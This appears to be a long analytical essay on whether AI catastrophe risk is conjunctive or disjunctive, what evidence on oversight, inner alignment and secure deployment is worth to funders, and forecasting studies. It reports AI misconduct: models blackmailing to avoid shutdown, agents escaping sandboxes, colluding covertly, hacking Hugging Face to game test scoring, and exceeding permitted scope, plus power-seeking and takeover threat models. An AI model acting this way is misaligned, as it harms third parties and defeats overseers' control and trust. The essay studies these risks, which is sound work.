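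Alex Lintz, who discussed the model with Soares, built a looser version with three pillars: technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy AGI. Lintz assumes that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. Avoiding this takes a total of 100 points across the pillars, which might be split 33, 33 and 34, or 90, 5 and 5. Each pillar generally needs at least a few points. For example, even a cheap, easy technical solution would be useless if the leading developers did not adopt it.

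If each pillar turns out either strong or weak, success under a points system can require all the pillars to be strong, only one, or something in between, depending on how much each pillar can contribute.

- If a strong pillar is worth 34 points and a weak one 20, all three must be strong.
- If a strong pillar is worth 50 and a weak one 20, any two strong pillars are enough.
- If a strong pillar is worth 90 and a weak one 5, one strong pillar is enough.

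Two people could accept the same rule and still disagree about whether success is conjunctive or disjunctive, if one expects a technical breakthrough that would leave little for anyone else to get right and the other expects modest progress at best. The pillars are also likely to be correlated. In Lintz's example, a foolproof way to read an AGI's mind would be worth 60 points as a technical advance, and would make another 60 easy to earn because decision-makers could see which systems were safe to deploy.

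### Catastrophe as a chain

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what would have to happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the previous ones are true.

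Soares assigned his own probabilities to the same premises in his comments, as did the forecaster Eli Lifland in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 90% |
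| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| This goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | 30% | 69% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had never thought the original figure was precise. Using low and high probabilities for the premises gave him overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

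He sees several places where the chain could break. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before deployment, unless systems hide them, and he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before a very costly one. A trillion dollars of damage is also only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of losing control of the world.

If catastrophe requires every premise to hold, making any one of them false prevents it, so success is disjunctive. But the first two premises, that people will be able to build powerful systems and will want to, are not about alignment. If both hold, the remaining four give a risk of about 10% on Carlsmith's numbers, 51% on Lifland's and 81% on Soares's. People could then prevent catastrophe only at the third, fourth or fifth premise. These roughly concern whether developers can build systems that would not seek power, whether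 they deploy systems that would, and whether people can stop the damage from spreading.

Catastrophe could also come by routes outside the chain. Carlsmith notes that someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive, so the product of his premises' probabilities is a lower bound on the risk. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. If he learned that one of his premises was false, he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century.

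### Do long chains mislead?

Yudkowsky thinks arguments like Carlsmith's produce low probabilities almost regardless of their subject. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the objection with a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best an even chance at each, and concluded that he had at most a 2% chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's reasoning implied only a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

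A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of successive stages can combine several mistakes. The probability of a late stage should assume that the earlier stages have happened, and people find it hard to imagine how much that would change their minds. For example, a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought. Forecasters may also overlook ways to skip a stage. And they tend to avoid extreme probabilities, including those near 1, so adding stages lowers the product whatever the subject.

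Soares makes the same complaint about Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he worries mostly reflects the method. If people give each step about a 50% chance, multiplying the chances gives 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate is between the two.

The table is a fairly good test of this, and the method does not seem to decide the answer. Three people used the same six premises and got 5%, 30% and 69%. Changing the number of premises mattered much less. Carlsmith's version with three premises also gave about 5%, though he had deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent. Soares's estimate was 77% with three premises and 69% with six. The fallacy would lower an estimate in this way, and Soares suspects he had fallen for it, but eight points is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith. Most of that gap comes from their different views on how hard alignment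 is and whether the damage would spread to all of humanity.

The probability that several things all happen is exactly the product of their probabilities, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier things happening, so Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far. Carlsmith thinks arguments differ in how conjunctive they really are. Multiplying is appropriate for a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. If a hidden factor links the stages, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, a good argument should make that factor a premise. Carlsmith thinks his own argument needs at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail to do so.

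In a more recent estimate, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. His estimate multiplies a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned, a 30% chance that better alignment methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the project down after near misses, and an 80% chance that the AI could then defeat humanity. The result depends heavily on whether each probability assumes that the earlier protections have failed, as he says his do.

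Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replies in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that telling yourself to condition on the earlier stages does not mean you have done it. There is some reason to agree with Harms. If ordinary training had failed, alignment would probably be harder than the blogger expects, and the more sophisticated methods would face the same difficulty. Raising those methods' chance of failure to 60%, and the chance that nobody shuts the project down to 70%, brings the total to about 9%.

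Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the other direction. Harms gives the example of someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Giving each year a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival results in a 63% chance of doom. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the related mistake of listing many separate routes to an outcome and slightly overestimating each. Ten routes with a true probability of 2% each add up to 20%, but someone who puts each at 5% gets 50%. In practice, people seldom do the sum and just say that the case is disjunctive, which leaves the impression that the total must be high.

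Soares lists many requirements for survival and concludes that survival is unlikely, so he considers whether he is committing the mirror image of the fallacy. He answers that survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities, because humanity's competence affects all of them, but that humanity is not competent enough for this to help much. This is a fair defence against careless multiplication, but it also means that someone who thinks humanity is more competent could accept his whole list and reject his conclusion.

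Soares's comments on Carlsmith include a shorter example, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Soares gives these conditions illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that the result depends mainly on how sure one is that humanity needs all three. If there is a 20% chance that it does not, and survival would be 80% likely in that case, the overall chance rises to 34%, and nearly half of that comes from the case where humanity does not need all three.

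### One system or many

One critic of Soares, writing on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the whole argument is useful, because one can split any event into as many "ands" or "ors" as one likes. Ten requirements that each have a 99% chance of being met still leave a 90% chance of success, so we learn little about how likely an outcome is by calling it conjunctive. The critic also thinks that some of Soares's requirements are nearly certain given the others, or have already been met, such as the requirement that people who work on alignment be involved in developing advanced AI. Arguments about AI risk can indeed be split in different ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for example, maps Carlsmith's premises onto a different set of claims, including one about whether AI systems will know if they are in training or deployment.

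Structure still matters to the value of information despite this objection. An overall probability can be split in many ways, but a funder still needs to know what would happen if inner alignment failed and oversight held, and the answer is the same however the probability is split.

The critic proposes that a catastrophe from any one AGI project is conjunctive, while a catastrophe from all projects over time is disjunctive. For the first project to cause a catastrophe, the system must have incentives to take over (35%), its developers must fail to align it (25%), it must get access to real-world resources (75%), and it must be powerful enough to succeed (80%). These probabilities multiply to 5.25%. Even with much more pessimistic numbers, the critic gets less than 50% for the first project. The critic estimates the risk from all projects together at about 25%.

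About five independent projects with a risk of 5.25% each would bring the combined risk to 25%, and twenty would bring it to 66%. The critic's total therefore holds only if later projects are safer or their outcomes are closely linked. The critic expects both, since developers should get better at alignment with practice and with help from AI. Without that improvement, even very good protection for each system may not be enough. In the disjunctive version of the running example, a single system succeeds with probability 0.998, but the probability that a hundred independent systems all succeed is about 0.82.

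This explains part of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. A single system can have several protections that back each other up, but if one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, every system has to be safe. Lifland makes a similar criticism of Carlsmith's report. He thinks it leads readers to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity. He would rather ask how the world could reach a stable state in which nobody deploys such a system, much as a board game player aims for a position that is likely to win. Carlsmith agrees that this kind of state matters, but thinks that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other questions.

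The chain across systems could also end early if the first safe systems helped people detect and stop dangerous ones, since later failures would no longer be fatal. Harms doubts this because even if most superintelligent systems were aligned, a single hostile one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life. So it matters whether advanced AI helps defenders or attackers more, and research on a single model's goals will not show that.

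The right structure therefore depends on who is deciding. A developer considering one release needs to know which protections can replace each other in that system. A government setting rules for an industry also has to consider how many systems there will be and whether the worst of them could undo the success of the rest.

### Do the layers of a safety plan replace each other?

Developers' plans often treat protections as backups. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, proposes building many largely independent ways of catching misalignment, so that a developer can correct a model even if its training went wrong. It compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Google DeepMind's plan from the same year uses monitoring and access control as a backup to training.

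The detectors in such a plan can replace each other, because one alarm is enough to reveal a problem. Acting on the alarm is a separate requirement. Suppose training instils sound goals with probability 0.6, as in the running example. If it doesn't, three independent detectors each have a 30% chance of missing the problem, so at least one catches it 97.3% of the time. Suppose also that the developer responds to an alarm effectively with probability 0.8. Then

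P = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.973 × 0.8 ≈ 0.911

Adding a fourth detector would raise P to about 0.917, while raising the chance of an effective response to 0.9 would raise it to about 0.950. With L = 4, the default is to proceed. Learning whether the developer would respond effectively is worth 0.2, because P is 0.6 if it would not, which is too low to proceed. Learning whether a particular detector would work is worth nothing, because even if it failed, the other two would keep P at about 0.89, which is high enough to proceed.

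Soares's requirements include that people in the organisation notice warning signs and tell real solutions from fake ones. Anthropic's reviewers had a mild failure of this kind when they dismissed correct warnings about defective training tasks. A plan with many detectors may therefore look disjunctive even though it depends on a few people who could ignore all the warnings.

Google DeepMind's backup has a similar limit. Monitoring can make up for bad goals only while the model runs on systems the developer controls, so even a plan built from backups requires secure deployment. AI monitors may also share failure modes with the model they watch.

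Some safety cases also rely on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, judged the risk from the models covered to be low, partly because they were unlikely to be capable enough. While models are this weak, their weakness can replace every other protection, but it won't last if they keep improving.

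Evidence about a model's goals can be worth most while people are still unsure how dangerous the model could be. Suppose the conjunctive model is right for a powerful system, but a system too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe regardless. Suppose also that whether the system is too weak is independent of the other components. If the probability that it is too weak is 0.9, P is 0.951 and, with L = 4, learning about inner alignment is worth nothing. If that probability is 0.6, P is 0.805, barely above the threshold, and learning about inner alignment is worth 0.4. If the system is certain to be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the default is to hold back and the value is 0.165, as in the original conjunctive model.

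For a single advanced system, the mixed model seems to fit better than either extreme. But we don't know how far oversight and inner alignment can make up for each other, and this may change as systems become more capable. A very capable model with bad goals might deceive its overseers. Oversight would then no longer be a backup, and the conjunctive model would be closer to the truth.

### What it is worth to learn the structure

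Suppose a decision maker assigns equal probability to the fully conjunctive model and the mixed model, in which success needs secure deployment and either oversight or inner alignment. In the running example, P is 0.513 in the conjunctive model and 0.912 in the mixed one, which average to 0.7125. This is below the threshold of 0.8 for L = 4, so the default is to hold back.

Learning that the mixed model is true would justify proceeding, with an expected payoff of 0.912 − 0.088 × 4 = 0.56, while learning that the conjunctive model is true would not change the decision. Learning the structure is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28, even if we learn nothing about the components.

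Learning that inner alignment holds would raise P to 0.855 in the conjunctive model and 0.95 in the mixed one, an average of 0.9025. The expected payoff of proceeding would then be 0.5125. Inner alignment holds with probability 0.6, so finding out whether it does is worth 0.6 × 0.5125 = 0.3075. Good news about oversight or deployment would raise the average only to 0.76 or 0.75, respectively, which is too low to justify proceeding, so finding out about either one is worth nothing.

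Knowing the structure changes the ranking of the components.

| Component | Value while the structure is unknown | Expected value after learning the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0 | 0.0575 |
| Inner alignment | 0.3075 | 0.0825 |
| Secure deployment | 0 | 0.1 |

Learning about inner alignment loses most of its value once the structure is known, because the two are substitutes. Good news about either is enough to justify a release, and learning both is worth 0.3625, much less than the sum of their separate values. Learning about oversight or deployment becomes more valuable because, if the mixed model turns out to be true, the decision maker will proceed unless one of them fails. A funder who has already paid to learn the structure should therefore study deployment next, if the studies cost the same.

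Even odds are an assumption, and the results change with them. Learning the structure is worth more than resolving any single component when the probability of the mixed model is between about 0.6 and 0.86. Below that range, resolving inner alignment is worth more, and above it, resolving secure deployment is. The value of learning the structure peaks at about 0.40 when the probability is about 0.72, where the decision maker is indifferent between proceeding and holding back.

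Researchers can study at least part of the structure directly. To find out whether oversight can make up for bad goals, they can train a model to have bad goals and see whether overseers who don't know what is wrong can catch the problem and prevent harm. *AuditBench* does half of this experiment with models that have hidden behaviours. It measures how often an auditor finds the problem, but not whether a developer could then correct it. If the overseers succeeded, that would favour the mixed model for systems of similar ability. It would be weaker evidence about much more capable systems, which might be better at hiding their goals than a model that researchers had trained to hide them.

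## Evidence on which component is weakest

The running example uses invented probabilities, but a funder needs real ones. Most of all, the funder needs to judge which component is least likely to hold, because in the conjunctive model that component is the most valuable to inspect if the tests are equally accurate. Experiments and security incidents from 2025 and 2026 bear on all three components. Most of them involved existing models, but the highest-stakes decision may concern a far more capable system.

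### Oversight

If AI does much of the future work on AI safety, someone will have to judge its quality, and often only expert opinion can settle this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell better safety research proposals from worse ones. They took 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic research programme and had a Claude model work out a question each one might answer, then write new proposals for those questions. Experienced safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

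Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is hard to tell from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored close to chance. General ability does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgement, although a benchmark of this size could miss a modest improvement.

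The gap between models and people may also be easier to close than it looks. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. The human standard is also shaky, since researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that experts find hard.

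The result is evidence that people can't hand this part of oversight over to today's models. It is much weaker evidence about oversight of far more capable systems, because the benchmark measures agreement with people. A perfect score would show that a model could replace a human reviewer, but not that either could judge work that people can't understand.

Trends across model generations are more direct evidence about future systems. Overseers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two comparisons make a short trend, but both are unfavorable for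 oversight, and Lindsey suggests that growing capability is the cause. His team at Anthropic now prioritizes tools that inspect a model's internal activity, as the lie-detecting probe in *Telling FIBS* does. If those tools improve fast enough, oversight could remain effective even as written reasoning becomes less useful.

Researchers can also study the gap in ability directly by having a weak supervisor train a stronger model. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) refers to an experiment in which Claude looked for effective ways to use weak models as teachers. Such experiments come closer to the situation people worry about with advanced systems. But researchers can score them only because they can still check the stronger model's answers by other means, which they might not be able to do with advanced systems.

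Evidence on how well monitoring works for current models is mixed. Anthropic checked its monitors against its own security incidents. Some would have caught all three main cases, but one kind would have missed the most serious case because the model's biased reasoning misled the monitor.

### Inner alignment

Training can usually improve a model's behaviour in the situations it covers. Inner alignment depends on what happens elsewhere, and there the findings conflict.

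Anthropic had earlier tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though those dilemmas were very different from the ones in the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

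The experiments show that alignment training can carry over to new situations. But a developer who had used only the first kind of training and looked only at the test score would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents describing different principles for an AI's behaviour, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. This resembles the CoinRun problem, in which two goals fitted the training equally well. Well-chosen documents substantially reduced misbehaviour, but the result still means that nobody can infer a model's values from the last stage of its training alone.

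Lindsey is less hopeful. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary judgement rather than a measurement, but he works with some of the most capable models in existence and was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published. His view fits Dung and Mai's finding that dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques they consider.

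In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most encouraging numbers. They gave AI agents one failure at a time to fix in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the benchmark scores to improve the method.

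The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

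This is good evidence that developers can remove failures they know how to measure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such failures so that they could test fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgement. The hard part of inner alignment is a goal that no benchmark reveals, and a method that taught a model to hide such a goal could appear to succeed. A 4.7-fold increase in model size is also modest compared with the jump to the systems that people worry about most.

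The behaviour of leading models in Anthropic's security incidents is less reassuring. Anthropic built a simulated version of the most serious incident, in which a hacking exercise had no solution within its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the real incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement in a short period, but the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave if the targets were real.

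Evan Hubinger, the first author of the paper that defined inner alignment, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, writing as evhub, 2025). A funder who shares his view should use a much lower probability of inner alignment when deciding about a far more capable system than when deciding about the next release.

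### Secure deployment

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several OpenAI models could hack into software. The models ran as AI agents on separate tasks, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. However, the agents reached the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

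OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Agents first communicated this way in mid-May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity later that month. But the people who handled a related outage in July did not know its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved in the communication, of which about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the test was scored, so they could pass without solving their tasks. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more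 than a thousand very long records, and they warn that these AI readers were often unreliable.

The incident shows a severe failure of security in one research setting. It is weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells, because the tests ran without many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service could reduce this more than a hundredfold. That result should raise a reader's estimate of how secure ordinary deployment is, but not by too much for advanced systems, because a developer's most capable models run inside the company before anyone else can use them.

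More capable models will also be harder to contain. The agents in July found and combined previously unknown security flaws, and OpenAI expects many other companies' models to reach similar ability soon. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. But security faults are relatively easy to repair once found. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training, built stronger isolation, and began to test it continuously with simulated attacks.

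Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much less serious events. Claude models ran commands on a server they should not have used, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that its owners had restricted, and bypassed limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. These cases add some evidence to that from the hacking tests, because the models overstepped restrictions without having been told to attack anything. They provide little evidence about whether a company could contain a model that was trying hard to escape.

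### What an incident reveals about each component

These incidents do not clearly show that secure deployment is the weakest component, because OpenAI attributes the July break-in to several causes. The models had learned to cheat on tasks and to persist when a task seemed impossible, which is a problem of inner alignment. The isolation failed, which is a problem of secure deployment. Monitoring that would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach was not running on those tests, which is a problem of oversight.

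Flawed tests made things worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. METR reports that many agents had impossible tasks. The test's developers had not intended this, and better checking of the tasks might have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

When protections back each other up, serious harm occurs only if several fail together, so counting failures in serious incidents doesn't show which protection is weakest. Suppose a test environment accidentally has internet access in 1 run out of 1,000, and a model with access misbehaves in 1 run out of 5. An incident will happen about once every 5,000 runs, and both protections will have failed each time, even though the model's failure rate is 200 times the environment's.

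Researchers have to switch off one protection to measure another. The UK's AI Security Institute did something like this when it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Because no misconfiguration was to blame, the 21% rate is fairly direct evidence of how the model behaves when it has the opportunity. The rate applies to one model doing one kind of task, without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its generally released models.

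Anthropic's other incidents needed more investigation because the internet access was accidental and the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. Investigators restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Claude Opus 4.7 knew throughout that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that it was not allowed to.

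As Anthropic says, perfect isolation would have prevented all of these incidents, but the experiments show that the models' dispositions were also at fault, in different ways. Whether isolation or disposition matters more depends on how the components combine. A funder who thinks isolation can make up for a reckless model will worry much less about the models' dispositions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. A few such investigations could help more with ranking the components than a longer list of cases would.

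### Failures that nobody sees

Even a perfect investigation covers only incidents that someone has noticed. Anthropic's July search, which found the first three incidents, left out a group of test records that also involved internet access. A fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only when the company assembled records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

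The second search is reassuring about one kind of failure, because a model that reaches the internet leaves traces, such as web addresses, that a program can look for. A hidden goal leaves no such trace until the model acts on it, and people may never notice a reviewer's bad judgement about a research proposal. Suppose deployment and oversight fail equally often, but people notice 90% of deployment failures and 10% of oversight failures. The record will then contain nine deployment failures for each oversight failure.

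Finding no failures in a component is weak evidence that it works. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning that its models would misbehave as severely as they later did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states more generally that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Differences in ease of testing also distort how weak each component appears. A security team can attack its own systems every day and know at once whether it got in. Baig and colleagues needed panels of experts, long discussions and strict filtering to test judgement about research, and ended up with 92 usable comparisons. Researchers will find more faults in a component that is easy to test, but they will also fix many of them, so the number of known faults could make a component seem weaker or stronger than it is. For much the same reason, Chen and colleagues'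 success in reducing ten measurable failures does not show that inner alignment is the strongest component.

The findings also measure different things. Agreement with experts in 60% of pairs, misbehaviour in 9 of 43 runs and an attack by 700 agents can't be compared directly, and none of them is the probability that a component will hold in a future system. Estimating that probability takes judgement about how much will change by then. For the next few releases, secure deployment is a strong candidate for the weakest component based on the record, at least inside the companies. For much more capable systems, inner alignment and oversight seem likelier candidates, because nobody yet has a good way to tell whether they hold. This ranking is tentative, and a well-informed reader could reverse it.

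### Two funders with the same evidence

Suppose two funders have read this evidence and still disagree. The first thinks the problem lies mainly in the models, because a model misbehaved in the British test although nothing was misconfigured, and because Lindsey thinks alignment training generalises poorly. The second thinks the problem lies mainly in deployment, because ordinary safeguards had a hundredfold effect and newer models misbehave less. For simplicity, suppose also that both put oversight at 0.95 and use the conjunctive model with L = 4.

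| Component | First funder's probability | First funder's value | Second funder's probability | Second funder's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Inner alignment | 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Secure deployment | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.165 |

Both get a joint success probability of 0.513, and both would hold back. But a study that settled whether inner alignment holds would be worth up to 0.165 to the first, and one on deployment would be worth nothing to her. The two values are reversed for the second. In practice, she might fund tests like the British one, which check whether a model misbehaves when given the opportunity. He might fund exercises in which a model is told to break out, so that the result depends on the security and hardly at all on the model's own goals.

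Another incident may widen the funders' disagreement if a failure of either inner alignment or deployment would have been enough to cause it and there is no evidence about which was to blame. On the first funder's numbers, such an incident has a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Once it has happened, she should put the chance that inner alignment failed at 0.4 / 0.46, or about 87%, and the chance that deployment failed at 0.1 / 0.46, or about 22%. The second funder should reach the same figures with the two components swapped. Although neither has made a mistake, each now thinks one component 65 percentage points more likely to have failed than the other, up from a difference of 30 points before the incident.

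They could still agree to fund both studies. Resolving both inner alignment and deployment is worth 0.405 to each of them, because each thinks there is a 0.54 chance that both components hold. Once the first funder has paid for her own study, adding his is worth another 0.24 to her, which is more than her own study is worth alone. They disagree only about which study to fund if they can afford just one.

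Test quality could also decide the question. The first funder's numbers for inner alignment match the running example, so she too needs a test that misses at most about 9% of unsound models. The audits that gave Anthropic no warning are a reason to doubt that such a test exists yet for a leading model.

The stakes and the costs matter too. If L were 0.5, the first funder would value a study of inner alignment at 0.2 and a study of deployment at 0.05. If the inner alignment study cost 0.25 and a good break-out exercise cost 0.02, even she should fund the exercise instead.

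## How much single questions move forecasts of AI catastrophe

Those two funders are invented, but real people also disagree about which evidence would matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people with very different views of AI risk what would change their minds, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers. The researchers collected most of the forecasts in 2023, so the study reflects opinions from well before the security incidents of 2026.

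### From interviews to questions

The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise that estimate a lot. The team used these events to write 75 questions, worded precisely enough that nobody should dispute the answers.

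Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and their answers helped the team choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then forecast 13 of the 75 more carefully, along with ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered three or six questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at about 17%.

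### Measuring a change of mind

For each question, respondents gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. The probability of extinction if it did not happen can be calculated from these answers and the respondent's present forecast, because the present forecast must equal the average of the two possible new ones, weighted by how likely each is.

The study measures the distance between an old forecast p and a new forecast q by their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

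q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The divergence is zero when the forecast stays the same and grows as q moves away from p. A question's score is the average divergence over its two answers, weighted by how likely each is. The team then divides this by the highest score any question could get, which is the score of a question that settles whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove on average. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes the score before this division as the mutual information between the question and the outcome.

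Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 20%, and a question is equally likely to raise it to 30% or lower it to 10%. Using base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.041 for the rise and 0.053 for the fall, an average of 0.047. Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would score 0.722, so the question scores 6.5% of the maximum. A score of a few per cent can therefore reflect a considerable change in a forecast.

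A question about an unlikely event can also score highly if that event accounts for much of a person's forecast risk of extinction. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting many people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. If that happened, this person's forecast of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. Futures in which this happens therefore account for half of the 0.1% (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005), and the question scores 25% of the maximum.

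That one answer also shows how much a single respondent can change the study's averages. The question ranked second of all those the superforecasters rated, with an average score of 3.55%. Without this respondent, the average would have been about 0.5%.

### What each side found informative

The table gives the average scores for six of the questions, as percentages of the maximum.

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
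|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| High AI investment but poor signs for safety by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI shuts many people out of money, votes or services by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |

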